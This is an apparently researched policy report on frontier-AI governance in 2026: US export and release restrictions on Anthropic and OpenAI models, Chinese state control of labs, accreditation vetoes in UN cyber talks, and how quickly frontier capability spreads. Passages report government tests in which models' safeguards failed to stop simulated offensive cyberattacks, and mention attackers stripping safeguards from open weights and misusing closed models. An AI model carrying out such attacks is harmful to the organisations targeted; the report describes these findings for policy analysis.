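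Ten days later the Commerce Department restricted AI models in another way, by sending Anthropic a confidential letter that required a licence before any foreign national could use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. The letter was an "is informed" notice, which, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains, lets the department impose a new export licence requirement on a particular company by notifying it.

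The letter applied to foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad. Anthropic could not quickly separate them from American users, so it switched off both models for everyone. It restored the models on 1 July, 19 days after the letter.

The legal basis was weak. The regulation that Commerce cited concerns military-intelligence uses in a list of countries that includes China and Russia, but the letter covered foreigners of every nationality and identified no such use. Using a model also probably does not count as exporting it, because a customer sends a question and receives an answer but never sees the model's weights or source code. Commerce had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules, and in 2016 it explained that potential access to a technology did not amount to receiving it.

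Commerce could answer that foreign labs can copy some of a model's abilities through distillation, which means asking it huge numbers of questions and training their own model on the replies. Anthropic itself has complained about this. But Harvard Law Review counters that the rule on giving technology to foreigners inside the United States exempts finished programs, even though people can, with effort, reconstruct source code from them. Legion Legaltech, another company, challenged the letter in court on 23 June.

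Anthropic nevertheless obeyed at once. In the short run, a government evidently does not need a strong legal case to make a lab withdraw a product, particularly if the two are already in court over another matter. A year-long restriction would cost the lab far more and give it a stronger reason to fight.

The government's motives are also in dispute. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that officials were continuing their feud with Anthropic and were not seriously afraid of the model. The Center for American Progress, though highly critical of the administration, concedes that the action may have been legitimate and that another president might have done the same. A foreign government would struggle to tell which account was right, because Commerce did not publish its evidence.

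### GPT-5.6 and de facto licensing

OpenAI restricted a release at the government's request, without a legal order. On 26 June it introduced its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners instead of the general public. OpenAI said it had told officials who the partners were, while RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) describes the federal government as having vetted them. Altman called the change of plan "bad news", and the company said this kind of process should not "become the long-term default". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch, so the request had delayed general release by about 12 days.

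The request was voluntary, so OpenAI could have refused it, at least on paper. But it had just seen a competitor lose its two best models, which made refusing harder.

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress argues that together these steps amount to a licensing system in practice, although none would alone. The government now sets the standards for new models and decides who gets early access and when the public may use them, all without a statute. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached much the same conclusion on the day OpenAI limited its launch. An essay on the think tank's site says the order had really established an involuntary system of advance approval.

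"De facto licensing" describes the pressure on the labs well, but it makes the arrangement sound more orderly than it is. An ordinary licensing system has published criteria, and rejected applicants can usually appeal. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* describes company-by-company interventions without clear rules, which is closer to what happened in June. The administration reportedly finished its framework in early August but did not publish it. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), published on the legal site Lawfare, explains that outsiders do not know which models the framework covers, who may read it, or whether it stops labs from sharing models with foreign governments.

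*Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) reports that Protect Democracy, an American campaign group, has gone to court for information about the framework. In November, The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) reported that officials were still withholding it. The secrecy would matter a great deal in a negotiation. If the framework does stop labs from sharing models abroad, a foreign government could not run its own tests and would have to rely on what the US government told it.

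### Where American control is weak

American rules for frontier AI have not lasted long. In October 2023 President Biden used the Defense Production Act to require developers of powerful models to report their safety-test results and their large computing clusters. Trump cancelled that order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. His administration also withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule, Biden's export rule on chips and model weights. It promised a replacement, but the form and timing were still unclear when Jenner & Block published *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*.

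Both decisions left gaps that mattered later. The Diffusion Rule would have created an export category for model weights. Without one, Commerce resorted to a poorly suited regulation for Anthropic's models in June 2026. The 2023 order had given officials a right to information about models and computing clusters, whereas under the 2026 order labs can choose whether to give access. Another president could cancel the 2026 order just as quickly, so a country that made concessions in return for American promises would have reason to ask for a law instead.

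The government also depends on companies for much of what it knows, as with Amazon's reported warning about Fable 5. Testing by the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation needs the labs' cooperation, and even basic facts about it can be hard to get. The Cairo Review notes that the department published, then soon removed, a page listing xAI, Google and Microsoft as having joined the voluntary tests.

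Letting an independent assessor inside a lab solves only part of this problem. The evaluation group METR had access to internal Anthropic data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers go faster. That concern is reasonable and serious for safety, but the redactions leave other governments to rely on METR's judgement without seeing what it was based on.

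Open-weight models are even harder to control. The letter of 12 June worked because Anthropic hosted the models and could cut off users' access. A developer loses that control once it publishes a model's weights (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*), so the government would have to act before publication. *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin 2026) finds that a series of Supreme Court decisions has left the government only a narrow legal path for regulating such models.

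### How China directs its AI companies

China has many more ways than the United States to direct a lab before a dispute becomes public. Besides security reviews, contracts and control over computing power, the state can use Communist Party channels, data rules, partnerships with state-owned enterprises and informal instructions to managers. Companies must also file and register their models. Officials with these tools seldom need to threaten a lab openly, and a lab that resisted would be very unlikely to sue the defence ministry and win, as Anthropic did in California.

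The Chinese state's influence over computing power could become especially important. The Cairo Review notes that China's current five-year plan covers leasing computing power, evaluating models, and monitoring and allocating computing power nationally. If officials carry this out, they should be able to see a large training run in a Chinese data centre while it is happening, but they would see less of a run that a lab carried out on rented machines abroad. The journal lists the loss of control over offshore computing among the developments that might lead Beijing to take firmer measures.

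Official plans describe what the Chinese state wants to be able to do, but reveal little about how often labs ignore guidance or negotiate their way around it. Chinese labs also appear to lack deep ties to the military industry, which may mean that the state has not pressed them as hard as it could.

China's existing rules deal mainly with AI that reaches the public. The James Madison Institute, an American think tank that opposes licensing, says the Chinese government holds "veto power" over which AI products its citizens can use and what those products may say. China's 2023 interim measures on generative AI apply to services offered to the public in mainland China and exempt systems that a company develops but does not offer to that public. A lab could therefore train a powerful model for its own use without triggering those measures, though officials might well learn of it by other means.

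The Chinese government has also let companies publish the weights of very capable models. Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 in July 2026 and scheduled its weights for release that same month. Woodward and Rogoyski write that British and American government testers found the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. In one of ten attempts, it completed a simulated attack on an entire company network. The power to stop a release is not enough if a government wants its companies' models to spread.

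The legislation China announced in November could extend control to earlier stages. According to ifeng's *China fits AI with a "safety valve"* (November 2026), the national economic planning agency said on 3 November that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems. If "whole life cycle" includes training and internal use, the law could fill the gap left by the interim measures and give officials a firm basis for demanding records. It would also replace some informal guidance with rules that foreigners could read. Much of the law's effect depends on questions the announcement left open, including whether the standards are compulsory, who inspects the labs and whether anyone outside China sees the results.

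### Stopping a release and verifying training

Both governments can stop a lab from offering a closed model to the public. This is much easier than verifying what labs train, as the table shows.

| Question | Stopping a release | Verifying training |
|---|---|---|
| What must officials know? | Which model they want to stop | Which large training runs are under way, including any that a lab has not declared |
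| What must the lab do? | Wait, or switch off access | Provide records and access for as long as the agreement lasts |
| How can another country check? | Try to use the model | Rely on chip monitoring, inspections or shared evidence |
| What can defeat it? | Published weights; use inside the lab | Hidden chips; computing rented abroad; methods that need less computing power |

The Commerce Department could stop Fable 5 with one letter because it needed to know little more than the model's name. None of the American actions in 2026 tested whether officials could find an unannounced model. The two products over which the government won cooperation were bound to become public because their makers wanted to sell them.

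An agreement on testing before release depends mainly on the power to stop a model and on testers who can tell when to use that power. The June cases suggest that Washington could enforce such an agreement against the large closed labs, at least for a few weeks at a time. A law would make that power more dependable, because a lab could not easily challenge it as a misuse of export rules and a new president could not revoke it alone. Conner wants Congress to give the president a temporary power to restrict models, subject to disclosure and court review. Members of Congress have already introduced two bills on the subject, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act.

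An agreement to limit models' capabilities or the computing power labs use to train them would also need verification. Any violation would happen during training, possibly months before anyone outside the lab saw a product, if anyone ever did. Woodward and Rogoyski complain that regulators already focus too much on the terms of release and too little on how companies run and contain their models.

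Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model. Suppose Washington had promised Beijing a six-week delay at every American lab. It could order the labs to wait, and they would probably say they were waiting. But the federal framework is voluntary and would not require them to prove it, so American officials could offer the Chinese government little beyond the companies' assurances. Even if Chinese officials knew exactly what their own labs were doing, they would have the same difficulty convincing Washington, which would not simply take their word for it.

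A sensible first step for the United States would be to put the 2023 reporting requirement into a statute. Labs would have to declare their large clusters and test results whether or not they were about to release anything. Officials would still need chip monitoring or inspections to find what the labs had left out. They would also need permission to share enough of the results to satisfy a rival.

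## Does it matter that companies are kept out of UN talks?

Governments depend on companies for much of what they know about computer networks and frontier AI, but any one government can keep a company out of the UN's formal cyber talks. Russia alone raised 43 objections to outside organisations in 2026. How much damage this does depends on what those organisations would have contributed and whether governments can get it elsewhere.

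### How an organisation gets into the Global Mechanism

Under the rules that UNODA publishes, outside organisations can join the Global Mechanism, the UN's permanent forum on ICT security, by two routes. A non-governmental organisation with consultative status at the UN's Economic and Social Council tells the secretariat it wants to take part. Any other organisation must describe its work and pass the non-objection procedure, under which a single member state can keep it out of formal meetings. Companies have to take the second route because consultative status is for non-profit bodies.

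A state that objects to admitting an organisation must tell the chair but need not give reasons. The chair shares whatever she has learnt with all the members and has up to three months to try to change the objector's mind. She can then propose admitting the organisation anyway, but this requires consensus, so the objecting state can block it too. Hakmeh and Kaspar (2026) point out in *Blocking Experts Will Weaken the UN's New Cyber Rules* that the organisation has no formal appeal.

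An organisation that is admitted keeps its place for the rest of the five-year cycle. It may attend the plenary meetings and the review conference, submit papers for the website and speak in a session reserved for outsiders. It may also speak after the states, if time remains and the chair agrees. Its contributions must be technical and "apolitical in nature", and it cannot take part in negotiations or decisions.

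At the first plenary, in July 2026, 14 organisations asked to speak in the reserved session and got four minutes each, according to the UN transcript. They included ICANN, which coordinates the internet's domain names, and FIRST, an association of teams that respond to cyberattacks. One was a commercial security firm, Italy's IMQ Intuity, so the rules don't bar companies outright. None was a frontier lab or a large software maker, although AI was one of the main threats governments discussed that week.

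### The objections of 2022 and 2026

The working group that preceded the Global Mechanism had a similar dispute in 2022. CADE's *Results of the accreditation of stakeholders to the OEWG 2021-2025 raises concerns* reports that 54 of 86 applicants were admitted, along with 17 organisations that had consultative status. The 32 excluded applicants included Microsoft, FIRST and Chatham House. The Cybersecurity Tech Accord was also excluded, according to SC Media's *Major tech groups, nonprofits iced out of UN working group*.

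Russia blocked 27 organisations that year, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Reaching Critical Will's *Cyber Peace & Security Monitor, Vol. 2, No. 7* explains that Ukraine objected to a few groups based in Russia because it believed they had a relationship with the government. The rejected applicants included the security company Kaspersky and MGIMO, the Moscow university that trains Russian diplomats.

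Microsoft (2022) complained that the vetoes had disproportionately affected industry. It suspected a political motive because the vast majority of the 32 vetoed organisations came from one of the UN's regional groups. The Tech Accord's response, *Industry Perspective Rejected*, warned that vetoes based on affiliation and location would polarise the talks further. Microsoft made its complaint in a written submission to the working group, so it could still give the group its views despite the veto.

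In 2026, organisations could apply from 7 to 30 April, and states had until 20 May to object. Hakmeh and Kaspar count 92 applicants, 50 of whom were unsuccessful, 43 because of Russia. The Dutch delegation gave the same figures in the opening debate, transcribed in the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026).

Other counts differ. EEAS's *EU Statement* (2026), from the EU's diplomatic service, reports 43 objections among 70 applicants, but the EU delegate told the meeting it was 50 out of 70. NAIIS, a Russian information-security association that won accreditation, also gives the number of applicants as 70, citing the secretariat.

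The two totals may measure different things. If 22 of the 92 applicants had consultative status, the other 70 would have had to pass the non-objection procedure. That would also explain why Switzerland accused Russia of vetoing almost half the applicants while Britain said more than half. By any of these counts, most applicants failed, compared with 37 percent in 2022.

| | 2022 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
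| Applicants | 86, plus 17 with consultative status | 92 (70 in some counts) |
| Kept out | 32 | 50 (43 in one count) |
| Objections by Russia | 27 | 43 |

Egriselda López, who chairs the Global Mechanism, contacted the eight states that had objected and invited them to speak to the organisations concerned. None changed its position. A veto in one round doesn't always carry over to the next. FIRST, Chatham House and MGIMO, which had all been kept out in 2022, spoke at the July plenary. Britain said, however, that Russia had now objected to six organisations that had taken part in the earlier working group.

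Three days before the plenary, Microsoft, the Tech Accord and 35 other organisations and experts signed Global Partners Digital's *Joint Multistakeholder Statement on the Objections to the Participation of Stakeholders* (2026). They accepted that states had a right to object, but argued that so many objections had turned the procedure into "a general bar to non-governmental participation". They asked the objecting states to give reasons and talk to the organisations they had rejected. Not all the signatories had been blocked, since FIRST and several others had accreditation.

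### The reasons for objecting

Russia's delegate replied that every state had agreed to the procedure and was entitled to use it. The delegate said the organisations Russia rejected would contribute nothing constructive or impartial, because they had made unfounded political accusations about who was behind cyberattacks or had spread propaganda against particular countries. Russia (2022) had also told the earlier working group that it decided only after thoroughly analysing each applicant's activities. Nicaragua agreed that an organisation engaged in activities against certain states would struggle to be impartial.

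Part of this argument is reasonable. Security companies do accuse governments of cyberattacks, and Microsoft once wanted a private body to do so officially. A government that denies such an accusation has reason to see the company as an opponent. The American delegate's remarks at the meeting did little to ease this suspicion. The delegate said that private Western companies that champion freedom of expression had created cyberspace, and that this was perhaps "the heart of the problem".

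But a single general explanation for 43 organisations is hard to test and even harder to believe. Poland said the explanation did not apply to a University of Łódź research centre that Russia had rejected. Estonia replied that criticism of a state is a normal part of diplomacy, and that the state can rebut it without silencing the critic.

Russia also seems to apply its standard unevenly. At an informal meeting in July, NAIIS argued that the Global Mechanism's most important function was to move towards binding legal obligations, according to its own account, *Substantive Work of the UN Global Mechanism Has Commenced* (2026). MGIMO made much the same case at the plenary. Both organisations are entitled to argue for this position, which the Russian government shares, but their argument is no less political than a company's report on who attacked its customers.

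The EU also vetoed the Russian security company Positive Technologies. Estonia, speaking for the EU, told the plenary that the company's group held a licence administered by the FSB, Russia's security service, and was under EU sanctions, and that the FSB had been a client of the company. The EU had also published its reasons, which gave Russia something specific to dispute.

The EU's test could cause trouble for American companies, however. Anthropic has had engineers working inside the NSA, and Microsoft sells technology to the Pentagon. China or Russia could truthfully write a similar letter about either company. A requirement to give reasons would discourage careless vetoes, but it wouldn't settle how close a company may be to its government before others can fairly exclude it.

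### The dispute over the thematic groups

The rejected organisations' best remaining chance to take part is through the Global Mechanism's two thematic groups. Canada, Switzerland, Britain and others maintain that these groups' meetings are informal, so objections don't apply. Britain pointed to a May 2024 session of the previous working group, where unaccredited organisations attended and contributed.

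Iran and Cuba both disagree. Iran argues that the agreed rules cover the whole Global Mechanism, so governments should choose expert speakers only from accredited organisations. China supports NGO participation in principle but wants the same rules everywhere. Its delegate argued that governments won't trust a group's conclusions, or accept them in the plenary's final document, if the group follows different procedures. In the afternoon session, the delegate added that countries wanting unrestricted discussions with NGOs could hold them in another conference room.

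China's point would be persuasive if outsiders were going to draft recommendations, but it is weaker if they only brief delegates and answer questions, because governments would still have to agree on every recommendation. EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security* observes that nobody defined "informal", and that what states do in these first years will be the starting point for the next cycle.

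The thematic groups will first meet in December 2026, to discuss protecting critical infrastructure. People can join online or in New York, according to APC's *Fostering gender-responsive approaches and human rights at the UN Global Mechanism*. UNIDIR reports that Australia and Egypt lead the group on emerging threats, and Malaysia and the Netherlands lead the one on basic capacities. At the close of the July plenary, López promised a geographically balanced roster of experts and guiding questions for delegates (United Nations transcript). If experts on that roster speak without accreditation, Canada's reading will have prevailed for now.

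### Expert, lobbyist and party to be bound

The American delegate compared the vetoes to holding an agricultural convention without inviting farmers. The comparison is apt because farmers know things about soil that ministers don't, want subsidies, and would have to obey any new rule on pesticides.

A company can take part in a negotiation as an expert supplying facts, as a lobbyist arguing for the outcome that suits it, or as a party bound by the agreement, promising to change its own conduct. Much of the disagreement over whether companies belong in the talks comes from people having different roles in mind.

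The UN cyber talks admit companies only as experts, and the rule against politics is meant to keep lobbying out. In practice, expertise and lobbying are difficult to separate. For example, a Microsoft engineer who explains how attackers use an unreported flaw works for a company that wants governments to report more flaws. Vetoing the company to prevent lobbying also deprives the talks of the engineer's knowledge.

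AI forums are generally more open to companies, partly because most of these forums have less power to impose anything. At the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, a company can inform and lobby governments in the same speech, but it takes no part in their negotiations.

The UN's Scientific Panel on AI can include lab employees, though only in a personal capacity. No more than two members can have the same employer, which stops one lab from dominating the panel but doesn't limit the industry's total share of seats. Members must disclose their interests, but disclosing a conflict doesn't remove it, so a lab's employee could still help assess evidence about that lab's models.

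Companies have had a larger role at the AI summits. At Bletchley Park in November 2023, leading labs met with ministers, and a group of governments and companies supported testing new models before release. In Seoul six months later, companies made their own safety commitments. In the G7, only governments drafted the code of conduct for AI developers, which they published in October 2023 and invited companies to follow. Since 2025 the OECD has collected companies' public reports on how they follow it.

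| Forum | Expert | Lobbyist | Party to be bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Mechanism, plenary | Yes, with accreditation | Not officially | No |
| Global Mechanism, thematic groups | Yes, but states dispute who qualifies | Not officially | No |
| Global Dialogue on AI | Yes | Yes | No |
| Scientific Panel on AI | Employees may serve in a personal capacity | No | No |
| Seoul AI summit | Yes | Yes | Yes, by voluntary promise |
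| G7 code of conduct | Through reports on their own practice | Outside the formal text | Yes, if they choose to follow it |

### What the cyber talks lost

It is hard to show that excluding companies changed what governments agreed to. A group with no company members produced the eleven norms of 2015. The working group that kept Microsoft out in 2022 added no norms, but this was mainly because governments disagreed about whether they needed a treaty. Microsoft's participation would presumably not have persuaded Russia to drop its demand for one.

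Companies also cooperated with governments outside the UN. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, notes that companies supplied governments with computing hardware and software in 2022, but that this engagement did not carry over to the UN talks. Microsoft could help Ukraine against Russian malware whether or not it was admitted to those talks.

When companies are kept out, states mostly lose knowledge, and some lose more than others. The United States can consult Microsoft directly, but New Zealand told the plenary that, as a small and isolated country, it doesn't always have ready access to such expertise, and that outside speakers help to reduce this disadvantage. Kiribati said that the excluded organisations were often the partners on which states like it most depend. Oman added that companies can identify threats that governments may know nothing about.

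Hakmeh and Kaspar make a similar case. They add that a rejected organisation can still send papers and hold events, but advice has less effect once delegates have a text and have settled into their positions. Both write from organisations that were denied accreditation, so they have a stake in the outcome. The small states don't have the same stake, which makes their complaint more convincing.

Admitting everyone wouldn't solve the whole problem. EU Cyber Direct expects well-resourced organisations from Europe and North America to supply most of the expertise, and many delegations lack the staff to use it. In its account, outsiders did influence the previous working group, but invisibly, because their influence rested on personal relationships. EU Cyber Direct proposes that delegates put specific questions to experts while a text is still in draft, and that reports record how delegates used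 the answers. This record would also help address lobbying, because other governments could see whose advice had shaped a text.

### Whether open processes produced more

Forums that include companies have produced more promises from companies, but few from governments. The Paris Call gathered many signatures but had little visible effect on states. Governments wrote the more specific Pall Mall code on spyware after listening to companies and campaigners.

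The Seoul summit is the strongest example of the benefits of letting companies sign, because labs published safety frameworks after it. States in the UN cyber talks have never asked any company to do the same. But taking part in the summit did not make the companies' commitments strict, and most of the frameworks still don't say when a lab would stop.

Letting companies into the talks therefore seems to help most when companies are the ones that must act. An agreement against destructive cyberattacks needs promises from governments, so excluding companies deprives the talks of advice but not of any essential signatory. Exclusion would do more harm if governments wanted an agreement on how fast software makers repair flaws, or on when a company like SpaceX may withdraw a service during a war. Companies have the decisive capability in those cases, and delegates who had not heard from them could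 easily write rules that nobody could carry out.

Most agreements on frontier AI would be of this second kind. Even if host states bound their labs by law, negotiators would still need evidence from the labs about what their models can do.

The non-objection procedure would work badly for that purpose. China could exclude every American lab and the United States could exclude every Chinese one, leaving each delegation with only its own companies' account of the danger. When states wrote the Global Mechanism's rules on outside organisations, they specified that the rules set no precedent for other UN processes. They can therefore choose different rules for AI, starting with a requirement to explain each objection in writing, as the EU did.

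## Will frontier capability stay with a few companies in two countries?

Most proposals for governing AI assume that only a few labs need controlling, and Belfield says so explicitly. Frontier training needs enormous data centres and scarce chips, so Belfield expects international governance to concentrate on five to ten of the world's biggest companies, with access to chips as the reward for accepting the rules. Belfield concedes that the proposals would be much less worthwhile if better algorithms, or ways of training a model across scattered sites, let others catch up.

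Building the best model is much harder than running a dangerous one. Probably very few companies will be able to build the best model over the next few years. But anyone who can pay for the hardware will be able to run a model about as good as the best one from several months earlier.

### What concentrates the frontier

The cost of competing keeps rising. Woodward and Rogoyski cite estimates that the cost of hardware and energy for a frontier model's final training run has grown about 3.5 times each year since 2020. On that trend, a single run will cost more than $1 billion by 2027. Data centres cost far more. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the initial cost of a typical one-gigawatt site at $38 billion. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

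A buyer with enough money may still be unable to get enough chips. Huawei's AI data centre in Inner Mongolia, which uses the company's own chips, has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The EU plans four or five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 imported processors each, while Colossus 2 already has about 550,000.

The leading companies also have an advantage in talent, though a less secure one. Research staff account for a quarter to half of a model's development cost, and Woodward and Rogoyski think that money alone cannot buy the know-how the leading labs have built up. But researchers can change jobs or countries and take much of it with them, and export controls can do little to stop them.

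### How far behind open-weight models are

Open-weight releases do the most to spread frontier capability. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag by finding the first day a publicly available closed model reached the same score on an index of tests. On 3 December, the best open-weight model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate of an average lag of about four months.

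Tests of hacking ability usually show a longer lag. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), estimated it at four to seven months in July, down from six to ten through most of 2025. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) put it at six to seven months in *The Epoch Brief*. AISI's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind, though across a wider range of fields that included cyber, mathematics and natural science.

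Three to eight months is therefore a fair estimate of the lag, though the true lag is probably somewhat longer because, as Raschka notes, labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Anthropic had Mythos Preview for two months before it sold anything comparable to the public.

Even so, the most dangerous abilities have spread quickly. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the Chinese model matched Anthropic's on three new simulated networks. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June, and Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November. Neither model completed AISI's hardest simulation.

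### Copying and theft

Distilling another lab's model is a cheaper way to catch up than repeating the original research, but it may copy some abilities better than others. Kimi K3 was only 95 days behind on Raschka's general index when its weights came out. But in UK AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it never gained full control of a target program in 41 exploit-writing tasks, while the best closed models did so in 20 on average. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a possible reason. Nobody has shown this, but it would make sense if closed models refuse most hacking requests, because a lab copying them would then have few useful answers to learn from.

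Theft could spread a capability much faster, because a thief who took the weights would have the frontier model itself, perhaps before the lab had released it. A single theft could undo an agreement that every lab had obeyed, so securing the weights is as important to such an agreement as any limit on release.

### How soon a new capability becomes cheap

Prices also fall quickly once a capability exists. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, summarise an Epoch AI study, which found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games of skill fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, reaching 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

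The cost of reaching a given score falls at a rate of about 75-fold a year when a model first reaches it, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge a premium until competitors arrive.

Suppose that a lab's new model can find and exploit a serious flaw in a common product for $10,000 worth of computing. A government can easily pay that, but a small hospital checking its own systems, or a petty criminal attacking them, might manage only $100. If the cost falls by a factor of *r* each year, the time in years until it reaches $100 is

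ln(10,000 / 100) / ln *r*

| Assumed fall in cost | Time to reach $100 |
|---|---|
| 75-fold a year throughout | About 13 months |
| Slowing steadily from 75-fold to 4.7-fold over two years | About 16 months |
| 13-fold a year throughout | About 22 months |
| 4.7-fold a year throughout | About 36 months |

Sixteen months looks like the best guess for a new capability because it follows the pattern Epoch AI observed. The calculation assumes that the cost of hacking falls as fast as the cost of answering benchmark questions, that the trend continues, and that the buyer needs no expert help. It also assumes that someone sells or publishes a comparable model, since the price would not matter if every developer withheld the capability.

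Some attacks are already so cheap that price is hardly an obstacle. In AISI's July tests, a long attempt to attack a simulated company network cost roughly $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which did not get as far. Attackers who can afford these prices are waiting for a better open-weight model, so the three to eight months by which open-weight models trail the frontier matter more than falling prices.

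### Reaching an old level and holding the frontier

This does not mean that a country can become a leader by waiting. In October the best open-weight model scored 160 on Epoch AI's index of cyber ability, close to the best closed models of April, but by then Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra had reached 171. Tabarrok (2026) adds in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* that the leading labs' own models also get cheaper at any given level of ability, so open models threaten their business less than it might seem. Staying at the frontier is a separate expense. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the cost of running benchmarks stayed flat or rose even as the price of reaching any given score fell, because developers kept using larger and more demanding models.

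An agreement that only has to cover the next frontier model can therefore still focus on a few labs. But one meant to keep a particular ability away from criminals for ten years would probably fail within a year or two unless it also stopped open-weight releases. The United States and China could try to stop future releases together, since companies in those two countries publish the leading open-weight models.

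A lag of a few months is still useful. AISI describes it as preparation time, when defenders with access to the best closed models can fix their systems before attackers get similar abilities without the safeguards. This helps only the defenders who have that access.

### The argument of *Sovereign by necessity?*

In an August 2026 paper on countries that may lack access to frontier AI, Woodward and Rogoyski argue that a state without a frontier lab can lose the best systems for defence while its attackers keep nearly equal ones. Its access depends on foreign companies and the governments with authority over them. Attackers can download open-weight models and remove the safeguards, or misuse closed models through ordinary accounts, as Chinese state-sponsored hackers did in 2025.

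Access to frontier models can end without warning, as it did in June 2026, when an American order cut off businesses and government users in allied countries from Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Their contracts usually gave them no remedy. Customers who bought the models through large cloud companies lost access at the same time, because the order applied to Anthropic as the supplier. Some customers had built the models into their daily work and had to stop in the middle of a task.

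The government relaxed the order selectively. On 26 June it exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, which was otherwise available only to approved American institutions. Fable 5 returned with tighter safeguards.

The episode proves that a host state can cut off its allies, but not that losing a frontier model leaves a country defenceless. Woodward and Rogoyski describe no attack that succeeded because of the withdrawal, and they accept that the danger is mostly in the future, since basic security failings still explain most break-ins. Much defensive work, such as sorting alerts and reviewing code, does not need the newest model.

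Their argument also has an internal problem, because if attackers can download a nearly equal model, so can defenders. Defenders would then be at the greatest disadvantage against attackers who have something better than open weights, such as the host states' intelligence agencies or criminals with stolen accounts.

Woodward and Rogoyski's partial answer is that defenders need more than the weights. Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips to run Kimi K3. At tens of thousands of dollars per chip, one installation would cost a few million dollars, which a government can afford but most hospitals cannot. Defenders also have to fix every serious flaw, because an attacker needs only one to exploit. So an older model gives a country some protection, but less than the best one would.

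Export controls on AI models may not last. The United States restricted exports of strong encryption in the 1990s but largely gave up by 2000 because the knowledge had spread anyway. Even if controls on AI models fail in the same way, a country that loses access for a year in the meantime could suffer real harm.

### What states without labs can do

#### Use their majority at the UN

States without frontier labs could easily outvote the United States and China in the UN General Assembly. But the Assembly's resolutions could not oblige either country to share a model, and a treaty would bind only the states that joined it. In 2017, 122 states voted to adopt a treaty banning nuclear weapons, and no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

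A majority could more usefully ask for fair procedures. Woodward and Rogoyski want like-minded states to develop norms on continuing access, with emergency exceptions for defenders. The General Assembly could endorse such norms, which would not prevent an abrupt withdrawal of access but would make it more embarrassing.

#### Set conditions for entering their markets

The EU has more leverage over the labs because they want its customers. Its AI Act applies to companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU, wherever they are based. Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce serious risks, and the European Commission can fine them up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover or demand that they withdraw a model.

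These powers can make a model sold in Europe safer, and a lab may then find it simplest to apply the same safeguards everywhere. They are much less useful for securing supply. The EU can exclude American models, but threatening to do so carries little weight when governments' main fear is losing access to them, and the EU cannot make Washington allow their export. Smaller countries have even less leverage, since a lab could leave most national markets without losing much revenue.

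#### Pool computing power

Several countries can share the cost of data centres that run models for their governments, hospitals and power companies. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a national system of this kind would cost from tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars, far less than competing at the frontier. They recommend storing the models' weights locally and regularly practising the switch from a foreign service to the domestic one.

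Keeping local copies of open-weight models matters because governments may restrict these models too. In July, the US government was reportedly considering limits on Chinese ones. Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and others publicly defended open weights, while OpenAI and Anthropic argued the opposite to officials. According to Mozilla, the government decided against a ban. China could also stop its companies from publishing their best models, for instance if someone used one to attack Chinese targets.

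Pooling resources will not make countries independent in AI. Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer draws about 5 megawatts, while a frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much. The United Arab Emirates has reportedly committed about $148 billion to AI since early 2024 and still relies on American chips. A shared system is still worth building because it can keep essential services running if a foreign model becomes unavailable.

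#### Negotiate for access

A contract with a lab can require notice and help with moving to another supplier, but it offers little protection when the lab's own government orders it to withdraw access. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore recommend agreements with host governments that would include published criteria for restrictions, consultation beforehand, exceptions for allies and some remedy if access ends.

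Host governments will want something in return for access. The Emirates accepted American export conditions and limits on cooperation with China. Some countries can offer better terms because they supply things the host states need, such as Dutch chipmaking machines and Taiwanese chips. Labs also earn a growing share of their revenue abroad, which gives them a reason to lobby for continued access.

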